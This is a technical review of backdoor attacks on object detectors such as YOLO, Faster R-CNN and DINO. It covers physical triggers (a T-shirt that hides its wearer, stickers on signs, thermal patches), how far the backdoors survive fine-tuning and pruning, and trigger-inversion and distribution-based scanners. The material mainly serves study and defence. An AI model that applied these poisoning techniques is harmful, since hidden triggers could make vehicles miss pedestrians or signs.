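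Heat maps from YOLOv3 show the backdoor in the 40 by 40 grid but not in the finer 80 by 80 grid. *CIS-BA* suggests that each cell of the finer grid is computed from too small an area of the image to include both the person and the umbrella. But YOLOv3 detects larger objects on its coarser grids, so the fine grid may have had no high "person" score to suppress. Tests with people far enough away to be detected on the fine grid would separate these explanations.

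Thermal infrared cameras record heat rather than colour, so they need a different kind of trigger. Researchers have attacked YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN using patches of a chosen temperature, which appear as a particular shade of grey. The ASR reached 98% on existing thermal images with software-made patches. The researchers also tested the attack with a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park. The attacker can restrict the backdoor to a range of temperatures, so that the same object triggers it when cold but not when warm.

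Size also matters here. When the patch was only a tenth as wide and high as the object, the ASR stayed at 98%, but accuracy for people on clean images fell by 36 points. A small grey square probably looks too much like ordinary warm or cold spots, so the detector began to react to those too.

### Differences between families with real triggers

The best-supported difference between the detectors is that Faster R-CNN resists disappearance attacks that rely on poisoned data alone. These attacks made it miss few people in Ma and colleagues' T-shirt videos, where its ASR averaged 14%, and almost no stickered signs in PTSD. The two teams used different triggers and objects, and one trained on real photographs while the other trained on images with pasted squares. An attacker who controls training can still hide about 60% of real signs from Faster R-CNN.

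The two camera tests gave opposite results for one-stage detectors. The T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet in at least about 98% of frames, while the sticker hid few if any additional signs from FCOS. This could be because the T-shirt detectors had trained on real examples, or because a shirt covers far more of a person than a small sticker covers of a sign. Training FCOS on photographs of real stickers, with the boxes deleted, would show whether it can learn a small physical trigger.

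DINO was also highly susceptible to triggers on real signs, but the evidence comes from one detector, one dataset and one kind of sticker. When Liu and colleagues tested their mug trigger on DETR, they used only pasted pictures.

These rates also describe single images, but a car's camera records a sign many times as the car approaches. At 80 km/h, the car takes 2.25 seconds to get from 60 metres to 10 metres away, and a camera with 30 frames a second records 67 images in that time. If the backdoor failed in a random 30% of them, the detector would still report the sign about 20 times. If it failed only at long range, where the sticker is a pixel or two wide, and worked in every later frame, the detector could miss the sign just when the car had to react. Dunnett and colleagues average over all their test images, so their 70% for DINO is compatible with either case.

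## What fine-tuning removes and what it leaves

The success rates so far are for detectors immediately after the training that gave them the backdoor, but many owners then fine-tune them. A company may download a street-scene detector and, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tune it to recognise its own delivery robots. Another company may suspect a backdoor and fine-tune the detector on clean photographs to remove it.

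Fine-tuning a detector for new classes or a new kind of image usually involves thousands of photographs and a new class layer, and the owner checks only whether accuracy is good. An owner who fine-tunes as a defence usually has few trusted photographs, since with a large trusted dataset they could train a detector from scratch. The classes stay the same, and the defence has worked only if the detector again detects objects with the trigger and labels them correctly.

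### Which layers change

When the number of classes changes, the owner has to replace the layer that outputs the class scores because it no longer has the right size. In Faster R-CNN, this is the last layer of the classification head. The RPN only separates objects from background, so it keeps its weights, as does the backbone. FCOS and CenterNet have separate output layers for classes and boxes, so the owner only has to replace the class layer.

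YOLOv3 computes boxes, objectness and class scores in one output layer per grid. That layer outputs 3 × (4 + 1 + 80) = 255 numbers per cell for the 80 classes of COCO and 75 for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. When fine-tuning switches from one dataset to the other, code that copies only layers of matching size therefore discards the whole output layer. This includes the weights for objectness, the score through which a deleted box affects YOLOv3.

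In DETR, one class layer serves all the object queries, so an owner can replace it and keep the queries, the encoder, the decoder and the box layers. Liu and colleagues did this as attackers when they gave a pretrained DETR a new class layer and trained it together with their mug backdoor. DINO has another class layer after the encoder, which helps choose where the queries start, so its owner has to replace both.

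The new layer starts with random weights, and its errors would disturb the old layers, so owners often freeze the old layers at first and unfreeze them later. When fine-tuning is purely a defense, no layer needs to be replaced.

Whether a backdoor survives a new class layer depends on where the network combines the trigger with the other evidence. Suppose the last layer computes the raw "person" score as

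$$z = w_p\,p + w_t\,t + b$$

where $p$ is the strength of the features that indicate a person and $t$ is the strength of a feature that only the blue T-shirt activates. Let $w_p = 2$, $w_t = -3$ and $b = -4$. A person in a grey shirt, with $p = 4$ and $t = 0$, has a raw score of 4, which converts to 0.98. The wearer of the blue shirt, with $p = 4$ and $t = 4$, has a raw score of −8, which converts to almost 0.

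Fine-tuning on clean photographs leaves $w_t$ nearly unchanged, because its gradient is the loss gradient with respect to $z$ multiplied by $t$, and $t$ is 0 in every photograph without the shirt. The weight may drift a little, because most training programmes shrink all weights slightly at each step and other blue clothes may weakly activate the feature. Replacing the layer is far more effective, because the new $w_t$ starts near 0 and stays there, so the wearer's score returns to about 0.98.

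The same attack could also produce a backdoor that a new class layer does not remove. If the layers below respond to the shirt by weakening the person features, the wearer might have a $p$ of only 0.5. A new class layer that learns $w_p = 2$ and $b = -4$ from ordinary people then gives the wearer a raw score of −3, or a confidence of 0.05. Fine-tuning would have to change the lower layers for the model to detect the wearer again, but clean photographs produce little gradient for weights that matter only when the shirt is in view.

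The backdoor that Raj and Arora trained into prompts for Grounding DINO is easier to remove, but deleting the prompts eliminates both the backdoor and the adaptation the customer paid for.

### From poisoned COCO to clean PASCAL VOC

Chan and colleagues trained a two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN, and a one-stage detector, YOLOv3, on poisoned COCO images. They then fine-tuned both on clean VOC images, starting from a lower learning rate than usual. The trigger was meant to hide people in the disappearance attack and to produce the label "person" in the others. The table also includes detectors that they trained directly on poisoned VOC images.

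| Attack goal | Detector | Poisoned COCO, tested on COCO: ASR (%) | Poisoned VOC, tested on VOC: ASR (%) | Poisoned COCO, then clean VOC, tested on VOC: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 98.1 | 93.8 |
| Generation | YOLOv3 | 95.8 | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 80.0 | 67.3 | 63.0 |
| Disappearance | YOLOv3 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| Misclassification, regional | Faster R-CNN | 62.8 | 88.2 | 18.1 |
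| Misclassification, regional | YOLOv3 | 59.4 | 75.7 | 17.6 |
| Misclassification, global | Faster R-CNN | 47.4 | 61.5 | 13.9 |
| Misclassification, global | YOLOv3 | 48.5 | 75.7 | 14.5 |

The disappearance ASR of Faster R-CNN seems to fall by 17 points, from 80% to 63%, but the two figures come from different test photographs. A detector poisoned on VOC from the start reached only 67% on the same VOC photographs. Measured against that, fine-tuning cost the disappearance attack about four points on each detector, and the generation attack four to six. Misclassification lost between 48 and 70 points. (The two identical figures of 75.7% for YOLOv3 may be a misprint, but the drop is large either way.)

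COCO has 80 classes and VOC has 20, so fine-tuning presumably replaced the class layers in both detectors. If so, the surviving part of the backdoor was in the features below those layers. The trigger would then still have weakened a person's features in the disappearance attack and produced person-like features in the generation attack.

Chan and colleagues attribute the drop in misclassification after fine-tuning to differences between the VOC and COCO datasets. VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector classify only 5% of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of cars. The dataset differences may explain the gap between televisions and cars, but they don't seem to explain why the rate for cars is also low, since the "car" class is much the same in both datasets.

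The scoring rule probably contributes to the difference between the misclassification and disappearance results. A misclassification counts only if the detector scores the false class above 0.5, whereas a disappearance counts as soon as the correct class falls below 0.5. If a weakened trigger leaves a car with a "car" score of 0.45 and a "person" score of 0.40, the misclassification attack has failed, but the car still counts as a disappearance.

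There is some evidence that this happened. After fine-tuning, the Faster R-CNN with the regional misclassification backdoor had an mAP of 72.5 on clean images and 41.8 on images with triggers, scored against the original annotations. For YOLOv3 the figures were 80.1 and 46.1. False "person" boxes can directly lower the average precision of only one class in 20, so the detectors must have become worse at finding other objects when the trigger was on them. mAP does not measure how many objects the detectors missed, but it should have fallen much less for a detector without a backdoor, since the chessboard pattern alone hid few people from clean detectors. An ASR of 18% therefore overstates how much of this backdoor the fine-tuning removed.

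### CenterNet with two more classes

Ma and colleagues tested adaptation on real videos, using the CenterNet they had trained to miss the wearer of the blue T-shirt. They assumed that a user wants the detector to recognise elephants and stop signs as well as the 20 VOC classes. They retrained it on clean VOC photographs plus COCO samples (300 for each existing class, 89 for elephants and 69 for stop signs), roughly 20,000 images in total. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with all reusable layers frozen, then for 50 more with every layer unfrozen.

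After fine-tuning, the average ASR on the 16 main videos with a visible trigger fell from 98.95% to 78.54%, while accuracy on the original classes held up in almost all cases. In the four videos where the wearer stayed within two metres of the camera, the ASR was 100% before and after fine-tuning. In the other 12, where people were up to 5 to 10 metres away, the average fell from 99% to 71%.

The results vary widely even among those 12. The lowest rate was 53%, in an outdoor video in which the wearer also turned sideways. Three videos at the car park entrance, with similar light and distances, gave rates of 95%, 70% and 68%.

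The pattern suggests that fine-tuning weakened the response to the trigger without removing it. A shirt that filled much of the image still hid its wearer completely, while a smaller or less clearly visible one often failed to. The close videos were also mostly indoors, with fewer people in view, so distance may not be the only reason for the difference. For a car, fine-tuning that removed the backdoor at 10 metres but left it at two would be a poor repair.

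The network had to learn its "person" heatmap from scratch on clean photographs because the number of classes had changed. It still gave the wearer low scores, which again suggests that the backdoor lies in the features below the last layer. Those layers were then trainable for 50 epochs, compared with 150 in the original backdoor training.

### When only the backbone is old

An owner can also download just a backbone, usually from an image classifier, and build a new detector on it. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put backdoors into classifiers and then fine-tuned the backbones for detection. They argue that a detector built this way tends to ignore the triggers of ordinary classifier backdoors.

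Their explanation is that a classifier classifies the whole picture, so it learns to associate the attacker's class with the trigger and its background together, and only weakly with the trigger alone. A detector has to put a box around the trigger itself, and the background no longer helps. Features useful mainly for classification may also lose influence when a new task needs different ones.

They then designed a backdoor to avoid both problems. Its trigger shares low-level texture with the target class, and they also showed the network the trigger without any background. This backdoor still worked after fine-tuning for detection on COCO. Its goal was to generate false boxes, the same goal that survived best in Chan and colleagues' test. A hidden feature in a backbone can therefore survive when everything above it is replaced, but only if the new detector can use that feature.

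### Defence with 50 or 100 photographs

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence on all four of their traffic-sign detectors. They fine-tuned each detector on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training set, with the settings they had used to train it on signs. Half of the tests used ordinary fine-tuning and half used sharpness-aware minimisation. They repeated every test ten times with different random images.

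Ordinary fine-tuning has little effect on a detector that already does well on clean images, because a low loss produces small gradients. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small shift in the worst direction:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le r} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon$ for the shift and $r$ for its maximum size. At each step, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance $r$ uphill, computes the gradient again at that point, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights.

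Sharpness-aware training can move a detector away from weights that perform well on clean images, because it favours weights whose loss stays low after the worst small shift. Suppose one set of weights has a clean loss of 0.10 that rises to 0.50 after that shift, and another has a clean loss of 0.12 that rises only to 0.15. Sharpness-aware training favours the second set, although ordinary training would favour the first. In classifiers, the neurons that carry a backdoor often have unusually large weights, so the version used for backdoor removal shifts large weights further.

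Neither method worked reliably. For the disappearance attack with the extra loss term, the ASR stayed above 40% in most runs on all four architectures, even with 100 images. The ASR was between 84% and 98% before fine-tuning, so a rate just above 40% would still mean that about half of the effect was gone. A clean detector would probably also miss some of the signs that the fine-tuned detectors still miss.

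For misclassification, the attack that only changes labels generally survived fine-tuning better than the attack with the extra loss term. The exception was FCOS, where the extra term made the backdoor more durable. The combination of the label-only attack, FCOS and sharpness-aware minimisation was the only one in which Dunnett and colleagues no longer consider the remaining backdoor a significant threat.

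The training order may explain part of this. The attack with the extra loss term started from a detector already trained to recognize the signs, while the attack that only changed labels trained the detector on the signs and the backdoor together. A backdoor added late may leave the weights close to a clean solution, so fine-tuning has to change them less to remove it. This doesn't explain why FCOS behaved differently.

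One hundred images is very little data for a defence. If the 50 epochs of the original sign training also applied here, each detector processed 5,000 images during fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues' CenterNet processed about a million in the phase with all layers unfrozen, and its backdoor still worked in most frames. But that detector was learning new classes from data that was not chosen to remove a backdoor, so the comparison does not show how well a million images would work for someone trying to remove one.

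### Searching for the backdoor during fine-tuning

Clean photographs do not activate the trigger feature, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot add it to them. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, get around this by searching for small changes to the image that have a similar effect:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

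The inner search adds a change $\delta$ to the pixels inside an object's box in a clean photograph, shifting each by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, until the detector tends to miss or mislabel the object. The outer step then trains the detector to find the object in the changed photograph. A small pattern can already make a backdoored detector miss a person, and the search is likely to find changes that exploit the same weakness.

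The defender does not know whether the backdoor hides objects or relabels them. One version of the search maximises the classification loss on the chosen object. Another optimises for both outcomes, raising a wrong class's score above the detection threshold or lowering all class scores below it, and gives more weight to whichever is closer.

Fine-tuning adds a repair term for each prediction matched to the object:

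$$L_{\text{repair}} = \log\left(1+e^{\tau - s_{\text{true}}}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{s_{\text{other}} - \tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the detection cut-off, $s_{\text{true}}$ the score of the correct class and $s_{\text{other}}$ the highest score among the wrong ones. The ordinary detection loss would dilute the correction among many unrelated predictions, whereas the repair term puts it where the backdoor acts.

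Dunnett and colleagues tested FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO using either 500 clean VOC images or 100 clean MTSD images, and drew each set at random five times. The table gives medians across the three detectors. ASR covers both disappearance and misclassification, while TDR covers only misclassification. The last columns give clean mAP as a share of its level before the repair.

| Repair | VOC: ASR (%) | VOC: TDR (%) | VOC: clean mAP kept (%) | MTSD: ASR (%) | MTSD: TDR (%) | MTSD: clean mAP kept (%) |
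|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5 | 9.8 | 98.1 | 72.2 | 35.9 | 105.3 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 94.8 | 15.6 | 99.5 | 65.3 | 42.7 | 93.1 |
| Pruning | 96.7 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 87.0 | 13.2 | 101.8 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 94.7 | 9.2 | 97.2 | 74.7 | 34.8 | 106.6 |
| Adversarial, maximised loss, random objects | 23.9 | 63.0 | 98.2 | 7.2 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| Adversarial, both goals, confidently detected objects | 16.3 | 67.6 | 90.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 90.5 |

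Both adversarial rows include the repair term. On VOC, ordinary fine-tuning was almost useless even with five times as many clean images as in the MTSD test, while the adversarial versions removed most of the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues recommend the version in the last row, which gave the lowest ASR but lowered clean mAP by about a tenth. An owner who cares about accuracy might prefer the row above it, which on MTSD cut the ASR to 7% and lost less than 1% of mAP.

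The shape of the repair term may cause part of that drop in accuracy. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so in the standard form the slope of each half of the term stays between 0.27 and 0.73. The term therefore keeps pushing the correct score up long after it has passed the cut-off, including for predictions whose boxes fit badly.

Two of the three attacks in the test were misclassification attacks, and the overall medians mostly reflect them. With the recommended version, the median misclassification ASR was 13% on VOC and 1% on MTSD, but the disappearance ASR was 38% and 25%. On VOC, all eight adversarial variants left a disappearance ASR between 36% and 40%. This narrow range suggests a limit that depends little on the variant. The limit could be the number of objects a clean detector misses, or one of the three detectors may be especially hard to repair, but the pooled medians are not enough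 to tell which.

The method needs few photographs. With a quarter of the clean data, the recommended version still reduced the median ASR to 27% on VOC and 11% on MTSD. It also lowered the ASR on real signs with stickers, although in some runs the detector recovered the correct class on far fewer of them.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network instead of retraining them. The usual method for classifiers ranks a layer's channels by how active they are on clean images and deletes the least active, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger.

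The table shows that this works badly on detectors, and more pruning does not help. The misclassification ASR fell below 50% only after Dunnett and colleagues had pruned more than 50% in YOLOv5, 60% in DINO or 70% in FCOS. By then clean accuracy had collapsed, and the detectors had not gone back to predicting the correct labels. They labelled fewer objects as the attacker's class because they detected fewer objects of any kind, which also raised the disappearance ASR.

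One possible cause is that the trigger shares channels with ordinary objects. A more basic problem for DINO is that the pruning method is designed for convolutional channels, and how to prune attention effectively is still an open question.

### Where the surviving backdoor is

The adaptation tests suggest that much of a surviving backdoor is in features below the class layer. On YOLOv5, Dunnett and colleagues' method lowered the ASR much more when the backbone stayed frozen, although the adaptation results would seem to favour retraining it. Freezing the backbone helped a little on FCOS and made little difference to the median ASR on DINO.

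These results are compatible, because fine-tuning can repair a detector without changing the layers that contain the backdoor. If the backbone weakens the features of a person's torso when it detects the T-shirt, the later layers can learn to rely more on the head and legs. Fine-tuning the whole backbone on very few images may also damage useful features faster than it removes the harmful ones. But repairing only the later layers leaves the backbone's response to the trigger intact, and someone who reuses that backbone could inherit it.

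In Faster R-CNN, the backdoor may also be in the head or the RPN, since the repair by Zhang, Liang and Li seems to have worked mainly by resetting one of them. Swapping backbones, heads or decoders between matching clean and backdoored detectors would be a more direct way to locate the backdoor, but nobody seems to have tried it.

DINO needed its own change because of how it matches queries to objects. In the street photograph, the two queries had matching costs of −0.5 and −0.2 for the person. If the search lowers the better query's "person" probability from 0.7 to 0.3, its cost rises to −0.1, and DINO matches the person to the other query instead. The next step of the search works on a different prediction. Dunnett and colleagues replaced this matching rule during the search with a simpler one that selects every prediction with an IoU above 0.5, and the repair became considerably more effective.

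### No family clearly loses a backdoor faster

Chan and colleagues' experiment is the best comparison of two detector families because it used the same attacks, clean data and test images for both. How much of the backdoor survived fine-tuning depended heavily on the attacker's goal and hardly at all on the detector. For disappearance attacks, the ASR after fine-tuning was 94% of the ASR from poisoning directly on VOC for Faster R-CNN, and 92% for YOLOv3. For regional misclassification, the figures were 21% and 23%.

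The *BadDet+* test covers all three families, but FCOS lost one kind of misclassification backdoor more easily than the other detectors and retained another kind better. This pattern is hard to attribute to one-stage detectors in general, especially since YOLOv5, also one-stage, did not show it. The later repair study left out Faster R-CNN and pooled its main results over the other three detectors.

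Dunnett and colleagues found that FCOS and YOLOv5 were easier to repair when the search for harmful changes used the original backdoored weights throughout, while DINO did better when it used the current weights. They suggest that DINO may be less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training. In this account, FCOS and YOLOv5 lost the repair, which worked at first and then faded, so the finding doesn't mean that DINO keeps a backdoor for longer. Another explanation they offer for the difference is that DINO's transformer head is more sensitive to the changed images.

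Fine-tuning also has mixed effects on backdoors in image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), 20 epochs of fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut the ASR of a convolutional network from 61% to 22% on traffic signs. On a dataset of small photographs, the ASR of another convolutional network and a vision transformer stayed at 99% or more. *Context is the Key* (2024) tested fine-tuning on vision transformers with 1%, 10% and 100% of the clean data. More data weakened the backdoor further, and on simpler tasks fine-tuning removed it.

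Even with one type of network, the effect of fine-tuning can depend on how the attacker installed the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to two sets of backdoored classifiers, and the ASR afterwards averaged 1.5% in one set and 36.9% in the other. It also tested a form of distillation in which a fine-tuned copy of the network teaches the original. This removed the backdoor in 13 of 14 cases when the teacher had lost its own backdoor, but in none of 14 when the teacher's learning rate had left it in place.

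The learning rate makes detectors especially hard to compare, because each family has its own usual setting. In the adversarial fine-tuning study, it ranged from 0.000025 for YOLOv5 to 0.001 for FCOS, with 0.000091 for DINO. If one of these detectors lost its backdoor sooner, the cause might be the learning rate rather than the architecture. Chan and colleagues used a reduced learning rate, which may also have helped their backdoors survive.

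Evidence is most lacking for transformer detectors. The published tests on DINO used at most about 1,000 clean images, and no one appears to have tested a backdoored DETR or DINO after the kind of long adaptation used on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and CenterNet.

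## Finding backdoors in each family of detector

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, but the owner may still be able to detect it. A scan before use examines the detector, so the owner can reject it if it appears to have a backdoor. A check at run time flags individual images that seem to contain a trigger. Cleaning alters every incoming image to try to disable any trigger it contains.

In the published tests, no family is consistently easier to check for backdoors than the others. Faster R-CNN takes the longest to scan. Transformer detectors have the least evidence, and none of the studies below includes DINO, which learned backdoors most readily in the three-family comparison.

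### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for a small pattern that produces the suspected behaviour. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers. The scanner has a few clean images $x$ and full access to the model $f$, and it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\ c\big)\big] + \beta\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels the pattern covers, $p$ gives their colours, and $c$ is the candidate target class. The last term penalises large patterns. In a clean classifier, a pattern that gets every dog classified as a cat usually has to be large. If a tiny one is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The attacker's choice of classes is unknown, so the scanner repeats the search for every ordered pair of classes, which means 6,320 searches for COCO's 80 classes. For disappearance attacks, $c$ is the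 background.

Searching for a trigger is much harder in detectors because they output so many boxes. SSD, a one-stage detector with anchors, produces 8,732 per image. In *Django*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) first tried averaging the loss over all boxes that overlap the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. In one backdoored model, 84 boxes met this threshold, but the true trigger changed only about ten of them. Suppose all 84 initially give the attacker's class a probability of $10^{-10}$, a loss of 23 each. Even if the search finds the exact trigger and the ten boxes reach a loss of zero, the average only falls to about 20, and most of the gradient comes from boxes that the trigger can't change.

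Disappearance attacks cause the opposite problem. In another backdoored model, 85% of the boxes around the object already counted as background without the trigger, so the average loss was low before the search had hidden any object. On a backdoored Faster R-CNN, the loss fell below 0.1 while the pattern's attack success rate was still zero.

Django therefore gives each box its own weight:

$$L_k = -\,\mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_k, b)\;\phi(\hat p_k^{\,\gamma};\,\mu_k,\sigma_k)\;\log \hat p_k$$

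Here $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of the suspected class for box $k$, $b$ is the object's true box, $\gamma$ is a fixed exponent, and $\phi$ is a bell curve whose centre $\mu_k$ and width $\sigma_k$ the search adjusts. The curve concentrates the search on boxes that have begun to respond but have not yet changed class. A backdoored detector tends to produce slightly raised scores for the attacker's class even on clean images, so Django also keeps only the class pairs in which this happens often, about 93 of the 6,320 on COCO.

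*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) extends the search to triggers that create false objects or move boxes. It starts by optimising a pattern for all candidate boxes, then multiplies each box's loss by its probability for the suspected class. A box with a probability of 0.3 then counts 300,000 times as much as one with 0.000001. The search uses the boxes before NMS, because NMS deletes boxes and so provides no gradient. *ODSCAN* also restricts the pattern to a polygon, and flags a model only if the pattern has an ASR of at least 60% and produces confident detections. The second condition matters because small patterns can fool many clean detectors too. One clean model misclassified a traffic sign as a similar sign 60% of the time when a patch covered part of it.

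### Scores on the TrojAI detectors

Both teams tested their scanners on models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which entrants try to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Two rounds covered object detectors. The table shows the results for models trained on synthetic traffic signs, the only TrojAI dataset here that covers all three families. ROC-AUC is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The counts for ODSCAN are calculated from its reported percentages.

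| Detector | Django: ROC-AUC | Django: minutes per scan | ODSCAN: backdoored models found | ODSCAN: clean models flagged | ODSCAN: minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.916 | 14 | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.875 | 35 | 11 of 12 | 2 of 16 | 13 |
| DETR | 0.916 | 4 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 16 | 3 |

Django did worst on Faster R-CNN and ODSCAN did worst on SSD, but neither gap is large enough to be strong evidence of a difference between architectures. Shen and colleagues list 24 backdoored traffic-sign models across the three architectures, or about eight each, so a single model could account for Django's gap. On COCO, ODSCAN correctly classified every Faster R-CNN model and 94% of the SSD models.

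The difference in scan time is more consistent. To include the attacker's class pair reliably, Django needed about 200 pairs on Faster R-CNN but fewer than 100 on SSD and DETR. Shen and colleagues suggest that two-stage training makes the backdoor's traces on clean images fainter. Cheng, Shen and colleagues attribute their own longer scans on Faster R-CNN to its larger number of parameters.

Shen and colleagues adapted three older inversion methods from classifiers and combined them with Django's shortlist. On DETR, these methods had ROC-AUCs between 0.53 and 0.76, no better overall than on the other two detectors, even though DETR outputs 100 boxes instead of thousands. A small number of boxes evidently doesn't make a backdoor easy to find unless the search also weights the boxes well.

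ODSCAN also did well on models its developers had not seen. On the competition's server, it came first in the later detector round with a ROC-AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the runner-up. It came second in the earlier, simpler round, with 0.951 compared with the winner's 0.963.

These figures give little information about weak backdoors, since the triggers in TrojAI's backdoored models have an ASR above 90%. A half-learned backdoor, like the one data poisoning produced in Faster R-CNN in the T-shirt study, could be harder to find. Shen and colleagues tested something similar by training SSD to give the attacker's class a score of only 0.51. Django missed that backdoor, although the trigger still worked on every object at a score cut-off of 0.1 and on 57% of them at 0.6.

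### Does inversion need a fixed pattern?

Ma and colleagues object that trigger inversion assumes a fixed pattern, but no single set of pixels matches their trigger, a T-shirt, in every frame. The TrojAI triggers, by contrast, are polygons with three to eight sides, none larger than 22 by 22 pixels, that software pasted into the images. Neither Django nor ODSCAN was tested on a real object in front of a camera.

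Shen and colleagues largely accept the limitation. They restrict their claims to static polygons, which they consider more practical in the real world, and leave more complex triggers to later work. But a $3.50 T-shirt is at least as practical a trigger as a printed polygon, which weakens their defence.

ODSCAN recovered close matches to the triggers in four backdoored SSD models, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The triggers were a triangle, a hollow circle, an irregular polygon and a picture of a traffic sign. However, the scanner was given the class the attacker chose, which removes much of the difficulty. In a second test, the trigger was the presence of two ordinary objects in the same image, with no added patch. ODSCAN classified at least 95% of these models correctly, on both SSD and Faster R-CNN, by finding a pattern that resembled one of the two objects. But the objects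 were synthetic traffic signs, which are nearly fixed patterns themselves because they are flat and look much the same in every image.

The T-shirt would be harder to find, because ODSCAN searches within a square that is usually 5% to 10% of the image's width. In a street photograph 416 pixels wide, that square is 21 to 42 pixels wide, while the wearer's box is 80 pixels wide. The search could still succeed if some smaller pattern also activated the backdoor. Ma and colleagues' controls make this less likely, because they suggest that a small pattern would have to imitate both the bear and the blue around it. No test of ODSCAN on the T-shirt detectors seems to have been published.

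### Counting predictions before NMS

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) proposed DistScan, a scanner that detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean images and counts how many of the predictions made before NMS fall in each class. In a clean detector, each class's share of these predictions should roughly match its share of annotated objects in the training data. Backdoor training shifts the shares, even on images without the trigger. For example, if an attack makes the detector label every object "person", "person" predictions tend to become more common on ordinary photographs too.

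DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c B_c \ln\frac{B_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c \ln\frac{R_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(B_c + R_c)$$

where $B_c$ is the share of predictions for class $c$ and $R_c$ its share of the training objects. Suppose the training data has 60% people and 40% cars. If 61% of a detector's predictions are people, $D$ is about 0.00005. If 80% are, it is 0.024. DistScan flags a detector when $D$ exceeds a threshold.

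Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 models with attacks that affect the whole scene at once. Each figure below is the percentage of 36 models (18 backdoored and 18 clean) that DistScan classified correctly, so one model changes the figure by 2.8 percentage points.

| Attack | YOLOv5, VOC (%) | YOLOv5, COCO (%) | Faster R-CNN, VOC (%) | Faster R-CNN, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False objects appear everywhere | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
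| All objects disappear | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 94.4 |
| All objects get one class | 100 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 |

DistScan scans the two families almost equally well, but only because it uses whole photographs for YOLOv5 and crops of single objects, ten per class, for Faster R-CNN. With randomly chosen whole photographs, accuracy on Faster R-CNN fell to about 68% on both datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the classification head, which trains on features from proposed regions rather than from full images. A simpler account is that most proposals in a whole photograph cover background, so their predictions provide little information about objects, whereas almost every proposal in a crop shows an object.

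Backdoor detection on Faster R-CNN is also sensitive to the lowest score that counts as a prediction. The model's head gives every region a score for every class, so without a cut-off all classes have the same count and detection accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. On COCO, accuracy was 95% with a cut-off of 0.0005 but 68% with a cut-off of 0.001. Accuracy on YOLOv5 stayed above 90% at every cut-off from 0 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave the best accuracy on the tested models, and their choice of cut-off and images also reflects results on those models. The figures for Faster R-CNN are therefore probably optimistic.

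The idea also works for DETR, which has no NMS, because it only needs the predictions before any filtering. In DETR, these are the outputs of all the object queries, including those that favour "no object" but give some other class a small probability. One photograph provides 100 such outputs, compared with 25,200 from YOLOv5 at its usual image size. Most of YOLOv5's outputs are near-duplicates, so the difference in information is smaller than the ratio suggests, but DETR may still need more photographs before its class shares stabilise. The one-to-one matching could also weaken the signal, since training pushes every unmatched query towards "no object".

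Wang and colleagues included DETR in a further test on VOC, along with YOLOv8 and three attacks from *BadDet*. DistScan's mean ROC-AUC over 18 combinations of detector and attack was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. DETR seems to account for six of the 18, so the average doesn't show how well DistScan works on DETR alone.

The same study found that ODSCAN missed every whole-scene attack, classifying all the models as clean. This contradicts ODSCAN's own results for the attack that gives all objects one class, where it classified 20 of 20 Faster R-CNN models and 19 of 20 YOLOv3 models correctly. Wang and colleagues say that ODSCAN assumes a solid-colour patch and so can't recover a chessboard. But ODSCAN's published method optimises the colour of each pixel, and it recovered a picture of a traffic sign. The datasets also differ, since one study used synthetic signs and the other used ordinary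 photographs. Until someone runs both scanners on the same models, ODSCAN's high scores are best treated as applying to conditions like TrojAI's.

Zhang, Liang and Li's module inconsistency analysis, which compares the two stages of Faster R-CNN, was also unreliable here, with accuracy between 50% and 89%.

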